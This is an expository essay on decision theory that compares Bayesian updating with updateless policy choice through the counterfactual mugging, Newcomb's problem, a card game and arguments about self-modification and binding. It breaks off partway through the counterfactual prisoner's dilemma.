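# Counterfactual mugging and other cases that test Bayesian updating in decisions

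## Updating on evidence, and when it agrees with planning ahead

Decision theory studies how someone with given beliefs and wants ought to choose. Its standard advice is to revise your probabilities in light of what you have learned, then take whichever action does best on average by the revised probabilities. In the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, anyone who follows this advice refuses a request for $100, which looks defensible. But in other thought experiments the same advice leads to choices that look absurd. This was one of two reasons the researcher Benja Fallenstein gave in 2014 for coming to favor paying. The advice may be wrong, or the strange cases may lack something that ordinary decisions have and that the advice relies on. To tell which, it helps to know why the advice works as well as it does in ordinary life.

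### A forecast and an umbrella

The textbook chapter *Sequential Decisions* has a small example that covers all the basic ideas. You must decide whether to take an umbrella when you go out. You don't know what the weather will be, but you can see a forecast, which is sunny, cloudy or rainy. Before you look, your prior probabilities, or your prior for short, are 0.7 for a dry day and 0.3 for a wet one. On dry days the forecast is sunny 70% of the time, cloudy 20% and rainy 10%. On wet days the figures are 15%, 25% and 60%.

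Suppose the forecast is rainy. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability you should hold after taking the forecast into account:

P(wet | rainy forecast) = P(rainy forecast | wet) × P(wet) / P(rainy forecast)

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The bottom is the chance of a rainy forecast whatever the weather, which is 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. So the posterior chance of rain is 0.18/0.25 = 0.72. Updating means replacing 0.3 with 0.72 and then using 0.72 to choose.

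To choose, you also need numbers for how much you want each result. The textbook gives a utility of 100 to a dry day without the umbrella, 70 to a wet day with it, 20 to carrying it on a dry day, and 0 to getting soaked. Adding ten to every number, or doubling them all, would not change any choice. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. After a rainy forecast, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.72 × 70 + 0.28 × 20 = 56, and leaving it has 0.28 × 100 = 28, so you take it. A cloudy forecast raises the chance of rain only to about 0.35, so leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 65 against 37. After a sunny forecast, the chance drops to about 0.08, and leaving it is again better, with 92 against 24.

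### Settling it the night before

You could also have worked this out before seeing any forecast. A policy is a plan that fixes an action for every situation in which you might have to choose. With three forecasts and two actions, there are eight policies here, and you can score each by averaging over all the combinations of weather and forecast, using only the prior. Never taking the umbrella scores 70, always taking it scores 35, and taking it only when the forecast is sunny scores just under 34. The best policy is to take it only when the forecast is rainy, which scores 77. Decision theorists call the policy with the highest average score ex ante optimal, "ex ante" meaning beforehand. An updateless agent follows the ex ante optimal policy, no matter what the agent has since observed.

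Despite the name, an updateless agent uses the forecast. The best policy includes taking the umbrella when the forecast is rainy, and the agent follows that policy. Someone who ignored the forecast would have to do the same thing every day and could score at most 70. The updateless agent keeps the prior instead of replacing it with the posterior and rescoring the options.

In *SUDT*, Fallenstein set out a toy formalism for this way of choosing. The letters stand for Simple Updateless Decision Theory, and the "simple" is in contrast to the more ambitious updateless decision theory of Wei Dai. A decision problem in SUDT has these parts:

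- a set of possible worlds, each written ω (in the umbrella problem there are six, one for each pairing of weather and forecast);
- a prior P that gives each world a probability;
- a set of situations s in which you might have to choose, where s stands for everything you know at that point (here, the three forecasts);
- the actions open to you in each situation (take it, leave it);
- the outcomes that matter to you, with a function o(ω, π) for the outcome that results in world ω if your policy is π;
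- a utility function u that scores the outcomes.

You then choose the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

EU(π) = Σ over all worlds ω of P(ω) × u(o(ω, π))

The outcome o(ω, π) in a world ω can depend on your whole policy π, including what you would do in situations that never come up in that world. This doesn't matter in the umbrella case, because whether you get wet today doesn't depend on what you would have done under a different forecast. It matters once somebody in the problem can read your policy. The formalism also doesn't record which situations you actually experience in each world, and SUDT's choice of policy doesn't depend on this.

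A commenter on Fallenstein's post asked whether the set-up assumes that all coin tosses happen before all actions, since your actions cannot create new worlds. That assumption would fail if someone tossed a coin only because of what you did. A standard solution is to let each world specify how every coin would land, including coins that nobody will toss unless you act in a certain way.

### Omega, and two ways to judge an act

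Nearly every case below involves an agent who can read your policy, conventionally called Omega. Omega is imaginary, wholly honest, and predicts people's choices with near-perfect accuracy. When Omega is involved, people disagree even about what the expected utility of a single act is. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the two standard answers. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what is probable given that you do it. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act only by what it causes. To work this out, you treat the act as if someone had set it from outside, cut its links to whatever caused it, and trace its effects forward while holding everything else fixed.

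Evidential and causal evaluation recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second, opaque box holds $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that you would take both. If Omega is right 99% of the time, evidential evaluation gives an expected $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both. Isaacs and Levinstein explain the causal view in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. The money is either in the opaque box or it isn't, and taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off either way.

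This dispute doesn't depend on updating. Between hearing the rules and choosing, you see nothing that bears on what the opaque box contains, so your probabilities are the same whether or not you update. Whether to choose by the prior or the posterior is a separate question, and you can combine either answer with either kind of evaluation. Soares and Fallenstein, for instance, discuss an updateless version of causal decision theory. The distinction matters because in several of the thought experiments, the absurd result depends on both a particular view about updating and a particular view about what an act's expected utility is.

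### The agreement result

Soares and Fallenstein remark that conditioning on what you have observed "is usually the best policy". A short proof shows when "usually" is safe.

Suppose that each world ω puts you in exactly one situation, s(ω), and that it is the same situation whichever policy you follow. Suppose also that your payoff in ω depends only on the action you take there. Write v(ω, a) for the utility of taking action a in world ω. The action that policy π prescribes in situation s is π(s), so the SUDT sum becomes

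EU(π) = Σ over ω of P(ω) × v(ω, π(s(ω))).

Now sort the worlds into groups, one group for each situation. Every world belongs to exactly one group, so adding up group by group gives the same total:

EU(π) = Σ over s of [ Σ over the worlds ω in group s of P(ω) × v(ω, π(s)) ].

The prior probability of finding yourself in situation s, written P(s), is the combined probability of the worlds in its group. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a world in that group is P(ω | s) = P(ω)/P(s). (The likelihood has dropped out because a fully specified world either contains the situation or does not.) So you can replace each P(ω) with P(s) × P(ω | s) and pull P(s) out to the front:

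EU(π) = Σ over s of P(s) × [ Σ over the worlds ω in group s of P(ω | s) × v(ω, π(s)) ].

The part in square brackets is the posterior expected utility of the action chosen at s, which is exactly the quantity that an updating agent maximises. Each term of the outer sum contains just one of your choices, and you can vary that choice without disturbing any other term. To make the whole sum as large as possible, then, you make each bracket as large as possible. A policy is ex ante optimal if and only if, in every situation with a prior probability above zero, it picks an action that is best by the posterior. Planning ahead and updating as you go lead to the same behaviour. (Worlds where you face no decision at all do no harm either, so long as your policy makes no difference to what you get there. They add the same constant to every policy's score.)

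The umbrella bears this out:

| Forecast | Chance of this forecast | Chance of rain given it | Expected utility of leaving | Expected utility of taking | Chance of forecast × better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.535 | 0.084 | 91.6 | 24.2 | 49 |
| Cloudy | 0.215 | 0.349 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 14 |
| Rainy | 0.25 | 0.72 | 28 | 56 | 14 |

The last column adds up to 77, the score of the best policy when we ranked all eight by the prior. *Sequential Decisions* reaches 77 the same way, by averaging over the weather and then picking the better action for each forecast.

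Updating also takes less computation than planning ahead, because the number of policies quickly becomes too large to list. With ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 situations an agent might be in, and with two actions in each, there are 2^1024 policies. An updating agent solves only the situation that came up, and the agreement result guarantees that it loses nothing by doing so.

### Why the agreement matters

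The proof establishes what economists call dynamic consistency, which means that the plan that looked best beforehand still looks best after the news comes in. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* describes dynamic consistency as the main justification for Bayesian updating, and adds that dynamic consistency also implies Bayesian updating. If you respond to each piece of news by adopting a new set of probabilities, you will be dynamically consistent only if those probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule gives. In the umbrella example, someone who sees a rainy forecast but keeps the chance of rain at 0.3 will leave the umbrella at home, because at those odds leaving it scores 70 and taking it scores 35. That person's overall policy then scores 70, when it could have scored 77.

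If this is the main reason to update, it applies only when updating carries out the best plan. In other cases, someone who still wants to choose by the posterior needs another reason. An obvious candidate is consequentialism, which Galanis (2021) discusses alongside dynamic consistency. It requires that your preferences after the news do not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen. The idea that you should choose for the world you are in is attractive, and ordinary expected utility with Bayesian updating satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Galanis points out that people who are sensitive to ambiguity, meaning that they treat unknown odds differently from known ones, generally cannot satisfy both. Omega can create the same conflict for someone with ordinary preferences.

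Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy in advance outperforms conditioning on the observation wherever the two methods differ, because an agent that chooses a policy can always imitate one that updates, but the reverse is not always true. This is hard to deny as a claim about averages weighted by the prior, since the updater's behavior is itself one of the available policies. But it won't persuade anyone who thinks an agent shouldn't care about those averages after making the observation.

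### Three assumptions

The proof leaned on three assumptions. They are worth writing out, because the thought experiments break them in different ways:

1. Your payoff does not depend on what you would do in situations that do not arise.
2. Your choice does not affect which situation arises.
3. There is one decision, by one person, in each world.

Each of them is needed. If Omega pays you in one world for what you would have done in another, a single term of the sum depends on several of your choices, and you can no longer improve them one at a time. If your choice affects which situation you end up in, the groups change with your policy, so P(s) and P(ω | s) are no longer fixed, and it is unclear which posterior to use. If a world contains several decisions, whether by several people or by one person at different times, it belongs to more than one group, or to the same group more than once,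 and adding up group by group counts it too often.

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a 2010 explainer, draws the boundary in much the same place. According to the explainer, the update-then-maximise recipe, taken exactly as stated, covers only games with one player who has one opportunity to act. It does not cover games where the player forgets, or games with "telepathic robots", mechanical beings that respond to your strategy before you have carried it out. Omega is one of these robots, and it can violate either the assumption about payoffs or the assumption about which situation arises, depending on what its prediction triggers.

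The assumption of a single decision is stricter than it needs to be. A doctor who orders a test and then uses the result to pick a treatment makes two decisions, and the choice of test affects which result the doctor sees. If the doctor remembers which test it was, they can work backwards, finding the best treatment for each possible test and result and then choosing the test with those treatments in view. The answer will match the best overall plan. This match can fail when a choice affects whether you come to face that same choice, and also when the decision maker forgets. The short post *udt as a nash equilibrium* describes ordinary expected-utility maximisation as, in effect, the updateless rule restricted to games with a single player and perfect recall. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) shows that forgetful decision makers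 can want to abandon the best plan halfway through, even though their preferences have stayed the same and they have learned nothing they did not expect to learn.

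## The counterfactual mugging

Nesov's problem violates only the first of the three assumptions, that your payoff doesn't depend on what you would do in situations that never arise. If updating fails here, it fails because that assumption is false.

### The problem and its closed exits

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Nesov imagines that Omega comes up to you and says it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over $100 on tails. Omega can work out what you would do on tails even when the coin lands heads and it never asks you. Nesov asks whether you would pay.

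Nesov rules out most of the easy reasons for paying. Omega is completely honest, so you can't hope that the coin really landed heads. Your choice affects nothing else in the world, so gratitude and reputation give you no reason to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't treat the $100 as an investment in future tosses. And you first hear of the arrangement after the toss. If you had known earlier, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused Omega, and then even a committed updater would pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000.

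The last way to avoid the problem relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If Omega's coin were a quantum coin, someone just like you in another branch would have received $10,000, so your willingness to pay would have made a real person richer. Nesov therefore adds that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches, which means that almost no branch contains anyone who receives the $10,000.

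You can refuse to pay without proving Omega wrong. Its prediction only matters on heads. On tails, it asks everyone to pay, whether or not they will, and doesn't announce what they will do. One commenter on the post suspected a trick because, if Omega is always right, it seemed already settled that you will pay.

Another commenter offered a more everyday version. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets, one of which wins $10,000, and only two are left. You are away, so a neighbor buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Two people replied that of course they would repay him. Others pointed out that a friendship is worth more than $100 and that you would want him to do you such favors again, reasons that Nesov had deliberately excluded. There is also no sign that the neighbor would have kept the winnings from a friend who wouldn't have repaid him, and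 without that link between the two outcomes, the problem is different.

### Two calculations

Treat dollars as utilities, and score the two policies by the prior:

| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if Omega asks | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

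Before the toss, the case for paying doesn't require a fair coin or a perfect predictor. With these payoffs, paying has the higher average whenever the prior chance of heads is above 1 in 101. Now suppose the coin is fair and Omega predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability a. Payers then average 5,000a − 50 dollars, and refusers, who sometimes get the $10,000 by mistake, average 5,000(1 − a). Paying has the higher average when a is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

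Someone who has updated gives tails a probability of 1 and will refuse to pay, whether they evaluate acts causally or evidentially. On causal evaluation, paying only leaves you $100 poorer. On evidential evaluation, you consider the probability of getting the $10,000 given that you pay and the coin landed tails, which is zero. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box because the choice is evidence about its unseen contents. In the mugging, you already know that the coin landed tails and that you won't get the $10,000, so paying can't be evidence that you will. The mugging therefore separates people who update from people who don't, regardless of which evaluation they use after updating.

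The two calculations disagree because the counterfactual mugging breaks the first assumption of the agreement proof, that your policy makes no difference to what you get in worlds where you face no decision. You have to decide whether to pay Omega only in the tails world, which contributes 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50 to the average for paying. An updater counts only this term, and refusing raises it to zero. In the heads world you have no decision to make, but a policy of paying adds 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 to the average. The second assumption holds because the coin alone settles whether Omega asks. The third also holds, provided that Omega can predict you without running a copy of you that faces the same choice.

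Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* uses this dependence to define which problems are fair tests of each approach. A problem is a fair test of a theory that updates if your payoff depends only on how you respond to what you actually observed, while a fair test of an updateless theory may also let your payoff depend on how you would have responded to other observations. An updater could reply that nobody should expect updating to do well in the mugging. That may excuse the lower average payoff, but it leaves open whether you should pay.

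Another response is that both calculations are correct but answer different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best act. The post *coherent care* attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann and finds something similar in Will MacAskill's criticism of a related decision theory, but it argues against the view. The view is plainly right about the arithmetic, but you have to make a single choice in front of Omega, and the two calculations recommend different ones.

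### Why refusing looks sensible

The agent who refuses to pay is right that the coin landed tails. Bayes' rule puts the probability of tails at 1, and the agent who pays agrees. An updateless agent pays Omega knowing that it won't get the $10,000, and it could still bet on tails if someone offered it a separate bet on how the coin had landed.

Refusing also costs nothing in the actual world. In Newcomb's problem, people who take only the opaque box usually leave far richer than people who take both, and a defender of one-boxing can point to that. But among the people whom Omega asks for $100, those who refuse always end up richer. Being someone who would refuse does cost you $10,000 if the coin lands heads, but in that case you have no choice to make, and the coin actually landed tails. One commenter on Nesov's post argued roughly that the toss is over and lost, it won't be repeated, and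 paying now can't raise the chances of winning.

Refusing also fits consequentialism as Galanis uses the term, because the $10,000 is both a forgone payoff and part of an event that didn't happen. Nesov grants that giving up the money seems absurd in your situation, and he closes by asking whether a decision that brings "only counterfactual benefit" can count as winning.

### Two earlier cases

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a better-known case related to the mugging. You are dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take you to town only if you are going to pay once you get there. When you arrive, you are safe and the driver cannot make you pay, so an updater keeps the money. The driver predicts this and leaves the updater in the desert.

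In both cases, the plan to pay is attractive beforehand, but you no longer want to carry it out when the time comes. However, the hitchhiker who pays has had their life saved in return. If the driver never makes a mistake, nobody who would refuse reaches town, so your choice affects whether you get to make it, which violates the second assumption. In the mugging, Omega does ask people who refuse, and they keep their $100. You can therefore pay the driver and still refuse Omega, on the ground that only the driver did anything for you.

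A closer precursor came from Joshua von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported it in a blog post, "Different Ideas About Newcomb Cases", which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 30 May 2007, almost two years before Nesov's post of 19 March 2009. In his case, you meet either a beggar or a god each day on the roads of ancient Greece. You can give the beggar a penny or keep it. The god gives you a gold coin if and only if you would have given a penny to a beggar, had you met one instead. Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions to maximize your expected utility now, and then to stick to the plan. The rule recommends giving the penny, even if you care only about yourself.

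Von Korff observed that if people could get food only in this way, everyone would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread. That makes the rule easier to accept, but it depends on repeated meetings. Nesov's version has no repetition, so people don't get to see the generous doing well.

### A biased coin and the end of the world

Fallenstein prefers a version with much higher stakes. Omega has tossed a coin that had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It landed heads, which in this version is when Omega speaks to you, and you must say either H or T. If you say H, Omega builds a friendly AI that secures a very good future for humanity. If you say T, everyone dies. Before the toss, Omega predicted what you would say on heads. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have built the friendly AI if it had predicted T and destroyed the world if it had predicted H.

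In SUDT, this takes only a few lines. There are two possible worlds, with P(heads) = 0.001 and P(tails) = 0.999. There is one situation in which you choose, hearing from Omega that the coin landed heads, and there are two actions. Give the good outcome a utility of 1 and the bad one a utility of 0. Then

EU(H) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001

EU(T) = 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999.

With only two outcomes, maximizing expected utility means maximizing the chance of the good one, whatever the exact utilities, as long as the good outcome's is higher. This version therefore avoids a small worry about Nesov's version, that $10,000 may not be worth a hundred times as much to you as $100.

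SUDT recommends T. But an updater, knowing that the coin has landed heads, is certain that H saves everyone and T kills everyone.

This version should make the updateless answer more attractive, because the plan of choosing T saves the world in 999 cases out of 1,000. But it also makes that answer much harder to carry out. Many people can imagine paying $100 to honor a good plan, perhaps partly because they can easily spare $100. Here you would have to destroy the world for the sake of one that you know doesn't exist, and it is hard to do that just because you would have agreed to it beforehand.

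Some commenters on Nesov's post also raised the stakes. In one version, Omega might have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had come up differently, but now asks you to murder 15 people. One person said they would do it, assuming Omega was trustworthy. Another objected that anyone who seems to face such a request has probably gone insane. This is good advice for real life, but it doesn't settle what to do if the story is true. Someone replied by suggesting a world where Omega is well known and has long kept such promises. The commenter who tried imagining this felt substantially less uncomfortable, which suggests that part of the horror comes from doubt about the set-up.

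But doubt can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change which option either calculation favors, so the size of the stakes can't by itself make updating right or wrong. Someone who pays Omega $100 purely because paying has the higher prior average is committed to choosing T as well, so anyone who pays but rejects T needs a reason that applies to only one of the two cases.

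### A card game without a mugger

The problem does not depend on Omega, who hands out money for a disposition and may seem to have designed the test to penalize agents who update. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game with the same structure in which nobody demands money. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. They play once, and Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

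Alice sees that her card is low. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, Bob will take a hidden card to be high, so with a high card she would lose a dollar whether she showed it or not. If she always hides her card, Bob learns nothing and says one half, which costs her 25 cents whether the card is high or low.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
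|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards, hide high ones | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always hide | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Showing low cards only some of the time is also worse than always hiding them. If Alice shows them with probability q, a hidden card is high with probability 1/(2 − q), and her average loss is 1/(2(2 − q)) dollars, which is smallest when q is zero. The result doesn't depend on the cards being evenly split. If the chance of a high card is h, always hiding costs h² dollars on average and always showing low cards costs h dollars, so hiding is better for any h strictly between 0 and 1.

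An updater holding the low card still shows it, because showing it costs nothing and hiding it can only lose money. The 25 cents that Alice gives up by hiding a low card corresponds to the $100, and the 75 cents she would save with a high card corresponds to the $10,000. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to the counterfactual mugging. One apparent difference is that Alice also has a choice when her card is high, but showing a high card never gains her anything.

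The game makes the failure of the first assumption seem much more ordinary. Bob makes an honest estimate, without trying to reward or punish anyone, and this alone makes Alice's payoff with one card depend on what she would do with the other. Anyone who says "no comment" only when there is something to hide has the same problem. An updater can reply that people in real life have to keep secrets repeatedly, and that hiding the low card seems wise because we forget that Alice plays only once.

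Intuition seems to respond to something other than the prior averages. Hiding a card seems natural, though before the draw Alice's expected gain from it is only three times her expected loss. Paying Omega seems odd even though the ratio is 100 to 1, and choosing T seems monstrous even though the ratio is 999 to 1.

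## The arguments for paying the mugger, and the replies

An updater agrees that paying has the higher average payoff before the toss, so citing the $4,950 average won't change their mind. They want to know why that average should matter once the coin has landed tails. People who would pay have given several answers, though some of these implicitly change the problem into one where an updater might pay too.

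### Rewriting yourself the day before

Suppose you learn today that Omega will toss its coin tomorrow, and that you can edit your own dispositions. Becoming someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average, compared with nothing if you remain someone who refuses. There is no result to update on yet, so even an agent who always updates on evidence would make the change. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* who worked on self-modifying AI systems thought this settled the matter, because any agent that refuses would rewrite itself to pay. The commenter spent little time on theories that are unstable in this way. The argument assumes that a correct theory of choice would not recommend its own replacement.

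The causal case for editing yourself to pay depends on when Omega gathers its information. If Omega studied you last week and will predict from what it learned then, editing yourself today can't change the prediction. The edit would only make you lose $100 on tails, so causal evaluation rejects it. Evidential evaluation still favors the edit, because making it is a sign that Omega expected you to pay. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) similarly observe that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem based its prediction on your DNA at birth, causal evaluation favors taking both boxes at every later point in your life, however far ahead you plan.

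*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies which agents would keep their own decision rule if they could change it. The paper describes a decision theory that recommends switching to another as "in some sense inconsistent". In its model, a policy assigns an action to each observation, and some actions are self-modifications, which force a particular response to some other observation. For every policy that includes self-modifications, there is a policy without them that produces the same outward behavior. Demski and colleagues then assume fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behavior, not on how the agent came to behave that way.

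Their first theorem follows from fairness. A self-modifying policy and its plain counterpart have the same score, so no self-modifying policy can beat the best plain one. An agent that picks the whole policy with the highest prior score therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In the mugging, "edit myself to pay, then pay" and "pay" both score $4,950.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent makes one huge choice and no later self remains for it to trust. They also consider an updateless agent that chooses one action at a time. Someone offers this agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and offers the buttons again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is probably red, it chooses red, though green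 twice would have been better. So an agent like this can have a reason to rewrite itself, even though it is updateless. To prove that it won't, they need further assumptions, including that the agent can judge how good its best action elsewhere will be before it knows which action that is. They describe all these results as sketches.

The updater can grant all of this and still refuse to pay. In Nesov's problem, you hear of the game only after the toss, so you had no chance to change your disposition beforehand. Also, a reason to acquire a disposition may not be a reason to act on it. Derek Parfit gives the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats stop working on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational. Similarly, it might be rational to make yourself into someone who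 pays, but irrational to pay.

It is still awkward to hold a theory that you would have discarded yesterday. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) thinks it counts in a rule's favor if the rule recommends itself, but he lists cases where a rule's failure to do so is harmless. You may expect to forget how a coin landed, to lose your present values, or to give in to temptation. In each case, your earlier self would want to overrule a later self that has got worse in some way. In the mugging, though, the self who faces Omega has the same values and knows more. Updaters can cite this in their defense, because the earlier self wanted to pay only while it didn't know how the coin had landed. But they must also accept that any updater who saw the problem coming in time and could edit themselves would have stopped being an updater. The argument is weaker when no such earlier moment existed,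 as may happen with a coin tossed before you were born.

### Being the sort of person who pays

Another argument from the 2009 comments doesn't assume that you can edit yourself. Suppose Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to hand over $100. You would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, this meeting is as likely as the one where Omega asks for money, so you should want to be that sort of person. The commenter concluded that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a certain situation, you should do it when the situation arises.

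Wishing you had been willing to pay isn't enough to justify paying. Someone in the thread swapped the amounts, so that Omega says it would have given you $100 if you had been willing to hand over $10,000 on the other result. You would wish you had been willing, since in the actual world it would have cost you nothing. But nobody would accept that bet in advance, because it loses $4,950 on average. You have to weigh the wishes you would have on each result against each other, which requires a probability for each result. The July 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two 0.5s in the case for paying come from. They describe what you knew before the toss. One commenter pointed out that, given what they knew when Omega asked, they would want to have committed to refusing, and they saw no reason to decide using only what they knew earlier.

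A variant from Demski and colleagues gives a partial answer. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. Omega asks for $10 on heads, and on tails gives you $100 if you would have paid. If, on tails, Omega considers only what you would have done after seeing the practice tosses you actually saw, the ex ante optimal policy uses those tosses, and you pay if the chance of heads given them is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay no matter what you saw. An updateless agent thus behaves as if it had updated on whatever Omega's prediction takes as given. Omega's method of prediction settles which probabilities to use, so the 0.5s aren't an arbitrary return to an earlier moment. The answer is partial because it helps only someone who already wants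 to follow the best policy.

The case for paying also depends on which predictors you might have met. A commenter invented No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. Being a payer is then worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars on average and being a refuser is worth 10,000p, so refusing is better when p is above about 0.33. Some people replied that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega is standing in front of you. But this reply updates on having met Omega, so someone who pays because of the prior average can't rely on it. That person can say that Nesov's problem doesn't include No-mega, but outside the puzzle they would need some reason to think that predictors who reward payers are common enough.

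The step from wanting to be a certain sort of person to acting like one still needs to be justified. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues against it using a case of blackmail. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, is a close relative of updateless decision theory. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. According to Schwarz, functional decision theory implies that you shouldn't pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. He thinks this is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and avoiding it "isn't on the table".

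In the mugging, you can no longer get the $10,000 either. If being a payer just means that you would pay, then refusing shows only that you were never one. If it means having a habit that will serve you later, Nesov stipulates that there will be no later occasion for it. So the claim that you should act like the sort of person you would want to be just restates the claim that you should follow the best policy. People who already judge actions by policies will find it obvious, but it gives others no new reason to accept it.

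### Binding

Philosophers had a similar dispute about agents who can't irrevocably commit to a course of action in advance. In a 2004 paper that Meacham examines, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that this inability can be a misfortune without being a defect of rationality.

In Satan's Apple, one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: half the apple, then a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10. Taking a single piece never changes whether she accepts infinitely many, so she is better off taking each one, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and finishes at 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would take, say, the first hundred pieces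 and decline the rest.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the case shows how useful binding is, and that standard decision theory isn't to blame for what happens to Eve. Meacham turns this into a Binding Principle, which holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. An updater could use this principle to defend refusing to pay the mugger. If you had known about the game and could have bound yourself before the toss, you would have bound yourself to pay. Your refusal therefore looks like the result of bad luck, because you heard about the game too late to bind yourself.

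Meacham rejects the principle. Giving an agent the power to bind herself adds options, so it creates a different decision problem. If a theory leads Eve to disaster, it doesn't help to say that she would have been fine in some other situation. He compares this with a defense of causal evaluation in Death in Damascus. You can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. As soon as you lean towards one city, causal evaluation favors the other, so you never settle on a choice. Some philosophers reply that you can settle if you are able to choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. But the coin gives you an even chance of survival where you previously had almost none, so this is a much easier problem than the original.

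He does accept a weaker principle. If no rule could avoid a bad result without binding, you can't blame a particular rule for failing to avoid it. But some rules do avoid it. His own example is cohesive decision theory, which recommends the act that you would have bound yourself to. It scores a strategy, meaning a complete assignment of acts to decision problems, as follows:

CoEU(strategy) = Σ over all worlds w of ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

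Here iu(w) is the utility you initially gave to world w, and ic(w : strategy) is your initial probability for w on the supposition that you follow the strategy. The supposition can be either causal or evidential. You then do whatever the best strategy prescribes in your present situation. If your initial probabilities treat Omega's coin as fair and Omega's prediction as tied to your strategy, paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero. Following the rule doesn't require willpower or having made a plan beforehand. The rule is close to SUDT, though Meacham arrived at it from a different literature.

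People have asked Meacham why anyone should act on their initial probabilities when they have better ones now. He replies that the question assumes that a reasonable act is one with the highest expected utility by your current probabilities, which is what is in dispute. He thinks we should judge a rule by how well its recommendations match our intuitions. This standard supports his view in Satan's Apple, where nobody thinks Eve has done well, but it helps him less with the mugging, because many people's intuition is to keep the $100. So even if Meacham has answered the updater's argument for refusing, the updater may be able to defend refusing by appealing to that intuition.

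Cohesive decision theory also has some strange consequences, as Meacham admits. For example, an alcoholic might enjoy the atmosphere of a bar but expect to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory implies that she should go, even though she doesn't expect to stick to that strategy.

### When Omega asks on heads as well

The next argument uses the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which changes the game so that refusing costs you money in the actual world. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

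| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

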